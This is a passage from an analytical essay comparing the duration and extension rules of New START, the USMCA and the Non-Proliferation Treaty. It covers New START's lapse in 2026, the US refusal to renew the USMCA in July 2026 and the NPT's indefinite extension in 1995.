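Trump again raised the idea of a three-way deal when he visited Beijing in May. He wanted the three countries to cap their warheads and claimed that President Xi Jinping had responded positively, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that he said no when asked whether this was an extension of New START that included China.

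Some older arrangements survived because they did not depend on New START. In June, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that the understandings on ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises were still in place, that the hotlines worked, and that Russia did not intend to dismantle them (Vesti, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*, 2026).

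Russia's tone on the main limits hardened. *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Russia's envoy in Geneva blaming Washington for the lapse. In August, six months after the expiry, Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. Ryabkov said in October that the two countries had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti in *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями* (2026).

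Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Cole (2026) noted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* that China avoided committing to three-way negotiations. The day after the summit, Ryabkov told reporters that it might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, RIA Novosti reported.

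To comply with New START, the United States closed four missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines. A law of July 2025 set aside $62 million for conversion work on these tubes, to begin after March 1, 2026, less than a month after the treaty's end date. A fixed expiry date lets a government prepare in this way for the end of a treaty's limits. The Federation of American Scientists expects reopening the tubes to take months if not years.

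Its estimates of what each side could add, if it decided to, look like this:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more warheads | About 400 more |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 more, realistically | 200 to 300 more, perhaps more later |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds |
| Speed | Bombers in days or weeks, submarines in many months, land-based missiles slower | Similar constraints |

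If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, each arsenal might nearly double. The Federation thinks this is highly unlikely and expects some early additions, then gradual increases. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either side has exceeded 1,550 deployed warheads since February, because the data exchanges that would have shown this stopped in 2023.

### How much the extension rule mattered

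The United States ended its participation in New START's limits by leaving a letter unanswered. It sent no notice, named no extraordinary events and needed no vote in Congress. Russia could also have let the limits lapse in 2021 if its parliament had taken a few more days to approve the extension.

Russia and China both blamed Washington when New START expired, and China's ambassador called the United States the "culprit" for the arms race. But Washington could easily dispute this by answering that the treaty had run its course and that Russia had stopped honoring much of it three years earlier. Withdrawal is easier to attribute to one government, because that government has to give formal notice. The first Trump administration withdrew from the treaty with Russia on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, but it let New START run toward its end date instead of giving notice. This fits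 the idea that letting a treaty lapse is politically easier than withdrawing, although the administration may also have thought New START worth keeping for its remaining months.

New START also capped extensions. The five-year extension in 2021 used up everything Article XIV allowed, whereas START I's clause would have let the two presidents agree to another five years in 2026 and again in 2031. The parties could still have amended New START, but Article XV requires an amendment to go through the same procedure as the treaty itself, which in the United States means a two-thirds vote in the Senate. From February 2021, the limits would therefore lapse as binding law unless the two countries ratified something new within five years, and they were on opposite sides of a war for four of those years.

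If Trump had accepted Putin's 2025 offer, the limits would have continued as a political promise that either side could drop at any time, and there would have been no inspections. Some specialists consulted by the Council on Foreign Relations saw no use in limits that nobody could verify. Others believed that Trump could get a legally binding treaty with inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told a Senate committee that if the United States ignored the offer and began adding warheads, Russia could quickly get ahead.

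Neither the United States nor Russia had an obvious advantage in an arms race against the other, since their arsenals were about equal and both had warheads in reserve. The American interest in letting the treaty lapse came largely from China, which was not a party to it. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, argued for a modest increase in US nuclear forces because China's growing force gives the United States more targets to cover. No clause binding only Washington and Moscow could have removed that motive. A different extension rule would have made acting on it more conspicuous, and perhaps three months slower.

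### Was a short term the price of ratification?

A defender of New START's design could reply that the Senate would never have approved a longer or self-renewing treaty. The American constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the senators voting. The vote on December 22, 2010 was 71 to 26, with 65 votes needed, so the treaty would have failed if seven supporters had switched sides. An indefinite commitment might have lost that many votes, leaving no limits at all instead of fifteen years of them.

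The record only partly supports this. According to Liang and Kimball, the opposition, led by Senator Jon Kyl, mainly demanded a long-term plan and budget for modernizing nuclear weapons. The Obama administration responded with plans to spend about $85 billion on the weapons complex over ten years, but Kyl still voted against the treaty. Any concessions the administration made to get the treaty approved were mostly financial.

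The Senate had previously approved arms treaties with no end date. It approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 to 2 in 1972 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5 in 1988. Both allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. Those Senates were less divided, so the votes do not prove that the Senate of 2010 would have done the same. But they make it hard to argue that an American government can ratify an arms treaty only if it expires.

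The cap is even harder to explain as a concession to the Senate, which voted 93 to 6 in 1992 to approve START I, a treaty that allowed any number of five-year extensions. A cap can still be defended because it ensures that the legislature eventually gets another say. In the United States the president can extend such a treaty alone, so without a cap a series of presidents could keep it going for decades without asking the Senate again. Members of the House Armed Services Committee complained in 2023 that even Biden's single extension had been "naive".

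The negotiators could also have protected each side's say over extension by letting the treaty roll over every five years unless one side gave notice, and by keeping the right to withdraw. A president or Senate majority that disliked the treaty could then have pressed for notice, while a government distracted by a war or an election would have kept the limits in place by doing nothing. No strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia has used this rule.

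The short term gave each side insurance of the kind Koremenos describes. Long called the security environment of 2026 "night and day" compared with that of 2010, because Russia's foreign policy is more aggressive, China's arsenal is growing fast and North Korea now has a small deterrent. The expiry date let Washington drop terms that it thought outdated. Koremenos's model assumes that the parties then renegotiate. In 2026 the treaty expired without a renegotiation, and Article XIV did not provide for anything to stay in place while the parties tried to arrange one.

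## The North American trade agreement: unanimous renewal with a ten-year delay

Like New START, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) continues past its term only if every party agrees. The three governments first decide ten years before the term ends, whereas New START lapsed while Russia was still waiting for an answer to its offer. The United States declined to extend the USMCA in July 2026, but all its obligations apply until July 2036.

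The USMCA replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 on July 1, 2020, and kept trade in most products duty-free. Wiseman (2026), in *The US, Canada and Mexico begin bumpy negotiations*, puts US trade with Canada and Mexico at $1.9 trillion a year.

### Articles 34.6 and 34.7

The rules on duration are in the agreement's last chapter, *Final Provisions*. Article 34.7 works like this:

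1. The agreement ends sixteen years after it entered into force, on July 1, 2036, unless each party confirms that it wants a new sixteen-year term.
2. On the sixth anniversary, July 1, 2026, the Free Trade Commission, made up of the three trade ministers, holds a "joint review". A party that wants changes can submit recommendations up to a month before.
3. During the review, each head of government states in writing whether that country wishes to extend. If all three do, the extension is automatic and the next review follows within six years.
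4. If any of them does not confirm, the commission holds a review every year until the agreement expires. The three heads of government can still extend it at any time by confirming in writing.

A new term apparently starts when the parties confirm it, not when the old one ends. CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026) reports that an extension in 2026 would have run until 2042. If terms do start at confirmation, governments that confirmed at every six-year review would always have between ten and sixteen years left on the agreement.

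Article 34.6 lets any party leave much faster, by giving six months' written notice. The party does not have to give reasons, and the agreement remains in force for the other two.

Under the two articles, if the United States stays in and never confirms an extension, the agreement ends in 2036 for all three countries, even though Canada and Mexico both want to keep it. If the United States withdrew, the wording suggests that Canada and Mexico could extend the agreement between themselves, because "each Party" would then mean only those two.

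### From a five-year sunset to a sixteen-year term

The first Trump administration proposed a much shorter term. The agreement would have expired after five years unless renewed, with the US president deciding whether to continue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). If the agreement had started on the same date, that decision would have come in July 2025, and a refusal would have ended it almost at once.

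A US trade official argued that the clause would keep agreements from going "out of date", and that getting countries to work on them takes "a fair amount of political pressure". So the proposal was partly about leverage from the beginning. Canada and Mexico objected that the clause would create uncertainty for investors. Much of the American business community agreed, and several members of Congress feared it would harm US companies.

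The administration also had a political argument. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) notes that Congress paid little attention to NAFTA after approving it, while candidates kept campaigning against it. By 2016 both major-party nominees for president wanted to renegotiate it. Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative who negotiated the USMCA, did not want another "eternal" agreement.

The sixteen-year term was a compromise that gave Canada and Mexico a long horizon for investors and the United States a regular opportunity to reopen the terms. No earlier US free trade agreement had such a clause.

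When Congress approved the agreement in January 2020, it required the U.S. trade representative to invite public comments at least 270 days before a joint review, hold a hearing, and report to Congress on the American position at least 180 days before a six-year review. If a country declines to extend, the trade representative must also report to Congress at least 70 days before each annual review on any reasons the country gave and on progress toward resolving its concerns. For a review on July 1, 2027, that report would be due by April 22.

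The law makes it harder for an administration to stay silent, as Washington did over New START, but does not force it to change its position. How much harder silence becomes depends on Congress. In December 2025 Trade Representative Jamieson Greer briefed two committees behind closed doors and said this met the law's requirements. Some members asked for a written report.

### The refusal of July 1, 2026

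The commission met online on July 1. Canada had supported a sixteen-year extension in a letter a month earlier, and both Canada and Mexico confirmed their support that day. Greer announced that the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form". He said it would keep working with both countries on the agreement's shortcomings and on US trade deficits.

The refusal had little immediate legal effect. The law firm White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) notes that tariff preferences, rules of origin, investment protections and dispute settlement continue unchanged. (Rules of origin set how much of a product must come from North America for it to cross the borders duty-free.) The refusal started the annual reviews, but by late September the three governments had announced neither a date nor a format for them.

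Amending the agreement takes longer than extending it unchanged, which would require only a letter from each of the three parties. An amendment needs the written agreement of all three and enters into force 60 days after the last of them reports that it has completed its legal procedures. In the United States, any revision that alters domestic law needs an act of Congress. By asking for changes before agreeing to extend, Washington made an extension slower to complete, even if all three parties came to want one.

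### What Washington has sought since

The United States has negotiated with Canada and Mexico separately. Before the refusal, it held two rounds of talks with Mexico on automotive rules of origin, steel and aluminum, economic security and other subjects. A third round followed in July. Wiseman reports that the American demands could effectively force both neighbors to give up some car production to the United States.

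Mexico has made concessions. Its president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said in November that Mexico had met practically all of Washington's demands on "non-tariff barriers", according to Animal Político's *Sheinbaum prevé llegar a un acuerdo comercial "definitivo" con EU en diciembre* (2026). El Financiero's *Trump pidió a México reducir déficit comercial para renovar T-MEC* (2026) reports that later that month Trump asked Mexico to reduce its trade surplus with the United States in return for renewal, and Mexico promised to buy more American goods. Sheinbaum said the two sides had settled 90 points.

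In return, Mexico mainly wants lower tariffs on its vehicles, steel and aluminum. According to El Financiero's *Sheinbaum y Trump firmarían acuerdo provisional en cumbre del T-MEC* (2026), an interim deal that lowers some of these tariffs is likely, and the two presidents could sign it at the G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15.

Talks with Canada went worse. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) reports that Canada's government left the talks in August. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Washington had tried to limit Canada's freedom to make trade deals with other countries, threatened protections for its language and culture, and insisted on steep vehicle tariffs. Greer disputed parts of this account.

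The United States then put a 50 percent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian exports, and Carney expects any deal to remove it (Percival, 2026, *Canada Expects Trump to Lift Sweeping Tariffs Under Trade Deal*). In September Canada imposed tariffs on a similar value of American goods.

By late November, Greer was saying "we are close" to a deal (Global News, *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says*, 2026). Canadian officials hope to reach a preliminary agreement around the same summit. They are also trying to stop Trump from carrying out his threat to double the tariff on cars from 25 to 50 percent on January 1 (Percival, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*, 2026).

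Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, told a parliamentary committee in November that Washington had so far been unwilling to accept fully tariff-free trade. Canada was now seeking the lowest possible tariffs on the fewest products. It is thus preparing for worse terms than those of the current agreement, which remains in force for another nine and a half years.

### The refusal and the tariffs

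The Congressional Research Service notes that American tariffs on Canadian and Mexican goods rest on US statutes and are separate from the USMCA. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on national security grounds, and Washington has used it for steel, aluminum and vehicles. Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 allows tariffs on countries that discriminate against American commerce, and it is the basis for the August tariffs on Canada. The president could have imposed tariffs under either section even if he had signed an extension on July 1.

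| Pressure on Canada or Mexico | Where it comes from | Would an extension on July 1 have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry in 2036 and annual reviews | Article 34.7 | Yes |
| Request that Mexico cut its surplus in return for renewal | The refusal | Yes in that form, though Washington could have offered tariff relief instead |
| Tariffs on steel, aluminum and vehicles | Section 232 | No, they were already in place |
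| 50 percent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods | Section 338, after the August talks failed | Probably not |
| Threat to double the tariff on Canadian cars | US tariff policy | Probably not |

Most of the pressure on Mexico and Canada seems to have come from the tariffs. Marcelo Ebrard, Mexico's economy minister, said in October that his priority for now was relief from the Section 232 tariffs, and that Mexico would open consultations in January for the 2027 review (Badillo (2026), in *En enero inician las consultas para la revisión del T-MEC*). The August talks with Canada broke down over tariff relief. As of late September, Washington and Ottawa had not announced official negotiations on the joint review.

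Trump's request to Mexico in November is the best evidence that the refusal to renew also matters, because he could not have offered renewal as a reward if he had already granted it. But Mexico also faced tariffs at the time, so it may have promised to buy more American goods in exchange for tariff relief, renewal, or both. If the interim deal lowers tariffs without extending the agreement, Washington will have obtained concessions and can still ask for more in return for renewal.

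CP24's *Charette says interim deal with U.S. deal possible after midterm defeats* (2026) suggests another reason for the administration to settle, unrelated to Article 34.7. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, and Democrats have said that ending the trade war with Canada will be a priority.

### What the delay changes

The ten-year delay between refusal and expiry removes most of the benefit of blocking an extension. Suppose freedom from the agreement were worth one unit a year to the United States. If it had given notice of withdrawal on July 1, 2026, it would have been free on January 1, 2027, and would have gained 9.5 units by the time the agreement was due to expire. Declining to extend gains it nothing over that period. A government that wants to leave sooner has to withdraw, which is politically harder.

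The existing text stays in force by default until 2036, so Washington cannot get new rules of origin just by waiting. It has to offer something or apply pressure from outside the agreement, as it does with the tariffs.

Canada and Mexico could also wait for a friendlier US president, as Russia did over New START in 2020. Trump's term ends in January 2029, when the agreement will have about seven and a half years left, and his successor could join an extension with one letter. The threat of expiry in 2036 therefore gives Trump little leverage, but waiting is expensive for Canada and Mexico because tariffs are already hurting them.

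But the protection shrinks every year. Nine years will remain at the 2027 review, five in 2031 and one in 2035. If the parties haven't extended the agreement by then, the United States will be able to threaten a lapse within twelve months, and the rule will work much as New START's did. Canada and Mexico probably have more to lose from a lapse because they depend more on the American market. Each annual review is also another opportunity to seek concessions.

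Drafters could avoid this by fixing the length of the delay instead of the end date. A treaty could continue indefinitely until a party gives notice, then run for ten more years, so the other parties would always have ten years to prepare. This would work only if the treaty had no shorter exit clause like Article 34.6, which lets any party avoid the delay.

Brookings does not think the mechanism needs a new design. It argues that the three governments followed the procedure correctly but overloaded the review with tariffs, migration, fentanyl and border security, and that future reviews should cover only the agreement itself. That would probably be better for the agreement, but a government that wants concessions on migration seems to have little reason to accept this limit, because the clause allows it to withhold its signature every year for any reason.

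### The effect on investors

The strongest argument against this design is that a refusal to extend can affect investment immediately, even though the agreement runs until 2036. For example, a company deciding in July 2026 whether to build a car-parts plant in Mexico for the American market might need three years to build it and then ten years of duty-free sales to recover the investment. Because the extension was refused, the agreement covers only seven of those ten years. An extension to 2042 would have covered them all.

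A plant that needs only five years of sales would still be safe if the company decided to build it in July 2026. If the company decided in 2029, construction would end in 2032, leaving only four years before the agreement expires. The delay thus protects fewer short-lived investments each year.

Some business leaders are less worried. After the refusal, Mexico's main business council emphasized that the agreement would stay in force for at least ten years (Torres 2026, *México y Estados Unidos concluyen tercera ronda de revisión del T-MEC*). The council has an interest in reassuring investors, so its statement is weak evidence of what companies will do.

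An extension would also have left every party free to withdraw on six months' notice, as Trump has threatened to do. Investors have never had a legal assurance longer than that. In July they lost only a political signal, since a president who has just signed up for sixteen years would find it more awkward to leave.

Nobody knows yet how much investment the refusal has deterred. Brookings argues that certainty was one of the agreement's main strengths but gives no investment figures. Even with figures, economists would struggle to separate the effect of the refusal from that of the tariffs, which changed during the same months and affect a plant's profits immediately.

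Uncertainty may also benefit the country that causes it. A company that fears new trade barriers can avoid them by building in the United States, the largest of the three markets. If enough companies did that, the United States would gain well before 2036 from refusing to renew, and the delay would remove less of the reward for blocking than it first appears. American consumers would bear part of the cost, because moving car production to the United States would raise the price of new cars, which already average nearly $50,000.

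## The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995: a majority vote that bound the minority

New START and the USMCA both need every party's agreement to continue past their terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed only a majority of its parties, and the majority's decision applied to all of them. The treaty became permanent in May 1995, although several governments said they could not support the extension.

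The treaty entered into force on March 5, 1970. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five promise not to pass their weapons on, and every party promises in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

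Article X.2 required a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties, including those that did not attend. The treaty had 178 parties by then, so an option needed 90 votes. Abstaining or not attending therefore had the same effect as voting against every option.

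No parliament had to approve the result, whereas Russia needed a new law to extend New START in 2021. Thomas Graham, in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989), explained that the decision would not amend the treaty, because Article X already authorized it. By joining, each government had agreed to accept whichever option the majority chose.

### Why the treaty did not start out as permanent

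The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote most of the text, wanted a treaty with no end date. This was normal in arms control at the time. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, has unlimited duration. An American draft of August 1965 would have lasted indefinitely and let any party withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardized its supreme interests.

West Germany, Italy and Switzerland were among the countries without nuclear weapons that opposed a permanent treaty (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland 2025, *A subtle call to greatness*). In November 1967 the Swiss government wrote that such countries could not take responsibility for "tying their hands indefinitely" unless the nuclear powers were moving toward disarmament. A country that joined would give up nuclear weapons at once, while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in return. Under a permanent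 treaty, that country would have nothing left to withhold if the negotiations made no progress.

Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, for the same length of time, for every government that did not give notice to leave. The negotiators replaced automatic renewal with a conference at which the parties would decide on extension as a group. Individual countries therefore lost the easy exit that Italy's proposal would have given them at the end of each term.

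### The three options

Article X.2 lists the options in one sentence without explaining them. South Africa's Office of the Chief State Law Adviser analyzed them in its *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* (1994). South Africa presented the opinion in January 1995 at the last of the four preparatory sessions for the conference.

An indefinite extension was the simplest option. The treaty would have no end date, but any party could still withdraw, and the parties could end it if they all agreed.

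A single fixed-period extension would probably have been the treaty's last. Article X.2 provides for only one conference, so the lawyers concluded that the treaty would end automatically when the period ran out. They considered the argument that the article could apply again, with a second conference, but found this reading too broad. *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025), from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, calls a single fixed period a "death sentence" for the treaty.

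The hardest phrase to interpret was "fixed periods". Four periods of five years would be the same as one period of twenty, and an endless series of periods would be the same as an indefinite extension. The lawyers reasoned that the drafters must have meant something different from both, so the parties had to be able to make a decision between one period and the next. They thought that a review conference, which the parties held every five years anyway, could make it in one of two ways:

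- under a "negative" mechanism, the next period would begin unless a majority voted to stop;
- under a "positive" mechanism, the next period would begin only if a majority voted for it.

If 80 of the 178 parties want the treaty to continue, 60 want it to end and 38 abstain or stay away, neither side has the 90 votes it needs. The treaty then ends under the positive mechanism and continues under the negative one. Diplomats called these the "green light" and "red light" versions.

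The best-known version was a green light suggested by George Bunn, an American lawyer who had helped negotiate the treaty, and Charles Van Doren. The treaty would be extended for twenty-five-year periods, each following the last automatically unless a majority voted against it. Bunn (1994) wrote that no task in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was more important than winning a lengthy extension. Their proposal would have kept the treaty in force by default and given dissatisfied countries a regular opportunity to threaten to end it.

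| Option | What happens when a period ends | Who favored it before or during the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | There is no period to end | The United States, its allies and Russia |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends | Nigeria, at first |
| Rolling periods, green light | The treaty continues unless a majority stops it | Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia and others |
| Rolling periods, red light | The treaty ends unless a majority renews it | South African officials, until April 1995 |

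The conference could not add conditions to the extension. Graham argued that a new substantive requirement, such as a timetable for disarmament, would be an amendment, which any nuclear-weapon state could veto under the treaty's rules. Countries that wanted disarmament could still use their votes on the treaty's duration as leverage.

### If no option had won a majority

Article X.2 does not specify what happens if the conference fails to decide. India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the United Nations in 1988 that the treaty would expire in 1995, although India was not a party. Nigeria, which was a party, also spoke of the treaty expiring a few months later and warned that some countries might have no incentive to extend it.

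Graham rejected this view. He argued that if the parties boycotted the conference, or met and failed to agree, the treaty would continue until a majority decided otherwise. He was then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He later led the American campaign for indefinite extension.

The text mostly supports Graham. Article X.2 gives no expiry date and does not offer ending the treaty as a choice. The twenty-five years ended on March 5, 1995, before the conference opened on April 17 and reached its decision on May 11. If the treaty had expired on its anniversary, the delegations would have had nothing left to extend. The South African lawyers also noted that interpreters should prefer the reading that makes a treaty most effective, which favors continuation too.

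The argument that the treaty would have expired if the conference had deadlocked rests on the word "extended" and on the drafting history. People do not normally extend something that would have continued anyway. If a deadlock had left the treaty in force for good, the two superpowers would have obtained by accident the permanent treaty that other countries had refused them in 1968. The compromise gave those countries bargaining power only if a failed conference put the treaty at some risk.

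A third possibility was that the treaty's status would be unclear. The political scientists John Simpson and Darryl Howlett wrote in 1994 that a "hung conference" would call the treaty's continued application into question. Governments that wanted to keep the treaty would have followed Graham, while one that wanted nuclear weapons could have claimed that it was free to build them. This seems the most realistic outcome, since no court could have settled the matter quickly.

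Just before the conference, the parties tried to prevent deadlock by agreeing that if no proposal had a majority, they would drop the one with the fewest votes and vote again. Deadlock was still possible, because the 175 delegations that came could have split 88 to 87 between the last two proposals, leaving both short of the 90 votes needed for a majority.

The uncertainty affected bargaining. If everyone had been sure that the treaty would expire in a deadlock, any group large enough to deny the others 90 votes could have demanded major concessions. Under Graham's reading, supporters of indefinite extension had much less to fear from a deadlock. Craig and colleagues conclude that opponents would have gained nothing from one and would have angered the United States.

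That goes a little too far. On Graham's own reading, a deadlock would have left the decision open, so a majority could still have chosen a fixed period later, which an indefinite extension ruled out. The size of the American campaign also suggests that Washington did not want to rely on its lawyers' interpretation.

### Finding ninety votes

The first difficulty was attendance. Only 84 of the 140 parties had taken part in the 1990 review conference. If the same number had come in 1995, they could not have extended the treaty even by a unanimous vote, because extension required a majority of all parties and membership had grown. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed moving the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small countries have diplomatic missions, and the parties agreed in 1993. The United States and its allies also encouraged more countries to join. The US Department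 of Energy paid for a representative of Palau, a Pacific island state, to attend.

Attendance was still poor at the third preparatory session in September 1994, when barely half the parties took part. Diplomats' reports from this period show that the Western countries did not yet have the votes, according to *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020), which records a meeting where former negotiators compared their memories with archival documents. The Western countries and Russia decided to collect sponsors for a resolution so that they could prove their majority before any vote.

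Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, describe how Canada gathered support for indefinite extension. Rauf was on the Canadian delegation, which identified 74 countries to lobby. Of these, 28 were undecided, 19 were leaning against indefinite extension and 27 were leaning toward it. The one-sentence resolution declared that the treaty would continue in force indefinitely. Canada began collecting signatures on April 19, had 65 by May 1 and reached 90 on May 4, one day before the deadline for proposals.

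Some supporters, including Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland, had held back because they feared that an early majority would force the decision through before the parties had agreed on anything about disarmament. Canada submitted the resolution on May 5 with 103 sponsors, and eight more had joined by May 11.

The competing proposals had far less support. Indonesia and ten other countries proposed rolling periods of twenty-five years and found three more sponsors. Mexico proposed an indefinite extension with specific steps toward disarmament, and did not look for sponsors.

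The opponents never united. Most belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mainly developing countries that had stayed out of the Cold War alliances. Nigeria preferred one short extension, Venezuela wanted twenty-five years and then another conference, and Egypt and other Arab states would not support any option without progress on Israel's nuclear program. The movement's ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, in the second week of the conference but failed to agree on a position. Rauf and Johnson think the rolling option might have attracted wider support if the movement's leaders had proposed it months earlier.

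### South Africa's principles

South Africa had joined the treaty in 1991, after dismantling a small nuclear arsenal. Its officials at first favored extending the treaty for rolling periods, with a positive vote between one period and the next. Du Preez (2026), who was the foreign ministry official responsible for the treaty, recalls in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that a February memo suggested fifteen-year periods, but that the foreign minister never formally decided on it.

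South Africa's position changed at a meeting in Pretoria on April 1 and 2. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, wanted a limited extension, and his adviser argued for one fixed period. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled them, saying the treaty was too important to put at risk. He proposed an indefinite extension alongside a set of principles that would carry moral weight. Du Preez and his colleague Peter Goosen drafted the principles overnight. Nzo presented them to the conference on April 19, along with a plan to strengthen the reviews that the parties held every five years.

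Accounts differ on whether the United States caused this change. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group led by Rebecca Johnson, wrote that South Africa moved under pressure from the United States and its allies, after failing to unite other non-aligned countries around rolling periods. Du Preez, who was at the meeting, found no evidence that American pressure influenced Mbeki, but he reports that letters to President Nelson Mandela from President Bill Clinton and the retired general Colin Powell led to the meeting. The United States therefore probably prompted South Africa's leaders to consider the question, even if it did not determine their answer.

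The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, used the proposal as the basis for private consultations with about 25 delegations, which turned the South African draft into two documents. One set out principles and objectives, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, negotiations to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The other provided for more meetings between review conferences, with a wider agenda.

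Western governments had not prepared any such offer. Onderco and Nuti's participants recalled that Western delegations had concentrated on lobbying and voting rules, though they knew they would have to give something in return.

### The dispute over secret voting

The parties never agreed on whether to vote openly or by secret ballot. Western and Eastern European countries wanted an open vote, in which each could see whether the others kept their promises. Non-aligned countries wanted secrecy, to protect themselves from pressure. Dhanapala and Rydell (2005), in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, report that even some countries ready to support indefinite extension wanted to vote in secret, as a sign of independence. The conference staff prepared for both methods.

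Malaysia's delegate said afterwards that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Du Preez also doubts that indefinite extension was sure to win. He believes many non-aligned sponsors of the Canadian resolution had no instructions from their capitals and would have voted for rolling periods. He cites two advocacy groups' survey of speeches at the conference, which found 63 to 73 delegations in favor of unconditional, indefinite extension and about 92 that were undecided or preferred something else.

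But speeches early in the conference are a poor guide to a vote weeks later. Rauf and Johnson counted about 80 countries in the same debate that supported indefinite extension in some form, ten that opposed it and seven that made other proposals. The rest were uncommitted. Du Preez writes that Canada did not make its list public, but Rauf and Johnson write that Canada read it out in a plenary session on May 5. More than 90 delegations attended each of two sponsors' meetings on May 10 and 11.

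By May 11 the resolution had 111 sponsors, 21 more than it needed to pass. It would have failed only if at least 22 of them had abandoned their public position and no other governments had supported it. Some sponsors might have switched in a secret ballot, but an open vote would almost certainly have passed the resolution. The voting method might therefore have mattered as much as the majority rule itself.

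### The decision of May 11

Dhanapala wanted to avoid a vote. He thought a public split over the treaty's future would damage it, and many of its supporters agreed. Just before the conference, the supporters had counted commitments from only a bare majority. The Acronym Institute explains that this would have been legally sufficient but politically inadequate, since the treaty has limited means of checking compliance and relies heavily on its members' support.

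He solved this by asking the parties to agree that a majority existed, rather than to support the extension themselves. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, quote the decisive wording, which said that "as a majority exists" among the parties for indefinite extension, the treaty would continue in force indefinitely. Even a government that opposed the extension could accept this as a statement of fact.

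The Arab states still had to be satisfied. Fourteen of them had submitted a resolution that named Israel, which had not joined the treaty and had nuclear facilities without international inspection. The United States rejected the reference to Israel. Egypt threatened to call a vote, according to Onderco and Nuti. Clinton was involved in the negotiations that followed. The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia then sponsored a milder resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

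On May 11, soon after noon, Dhanapala asked whether anyone objected to the three decisions on the review process, the principles and the extension. Nobody did, and he declared them adopted. The Middle East resolution followed. The objections came a few minutes later, when delegates explained their positions. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) preserves them:

- Malaysia said the decision did not have the conference's consensus and would give the nuclear powers a "carte blanche".
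- Nigeria said it could not support indefinite extension but would not stand in the way of the majority.
- Syria said it could not agree to any extension unless Israel joined the treaty.
- Jordan still preferred rolling periods but deferred to the majority.
- Iran called the result a "conditional indefinite extension", because the other two decisions had made it possible.

Iran was legally wrong. Dhanapala and Rydell acknowledge that the extension was legally binding and that the other two decisions were only politically binding. The treaty would still be permanent even if the nuclear powers ignored the principles.

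Malaysia and Nigeria both said in the same speeches that they remained committed to the treaty. It continued to bind them without a new signature or ratification. Under the majority rule, a government that disliked the result therefore had to withdraw openly or accept it.

### Did the United States outmaneuver most of the members?

Craig and colleagues argue that the United States defeated a large majority of countries that wanted to make extension depend on disarmament. During the Cold War, a country under American pressure could turn to the Soviet Union, but by 1995 that option was gone. They say this is why the United States could obtain the permanent treaty that both superpowers together had failed to get in 1968.

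There is good evidence of pressure. Clinton sent what the *New York Times* called "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico. Shortly before the conference, his secretary of state pointed out that American aid had saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela's ambassador resigned in the conference's last week because his government had dropped its opposition under what he described as outside pressure. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, accepted that powerful countries had applied pressure, but thought it simplistic to explain the outcome as a power play by the nuclear states.

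Craig and colleagues also point out that countries without nuclear weapons received little in return. The principles were not enforceable. The test ban treaty was finished in 1996 but has never entered into force, and negotiations on fissile material for weapons have not begun. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty was permanent, countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to withhold an extension.

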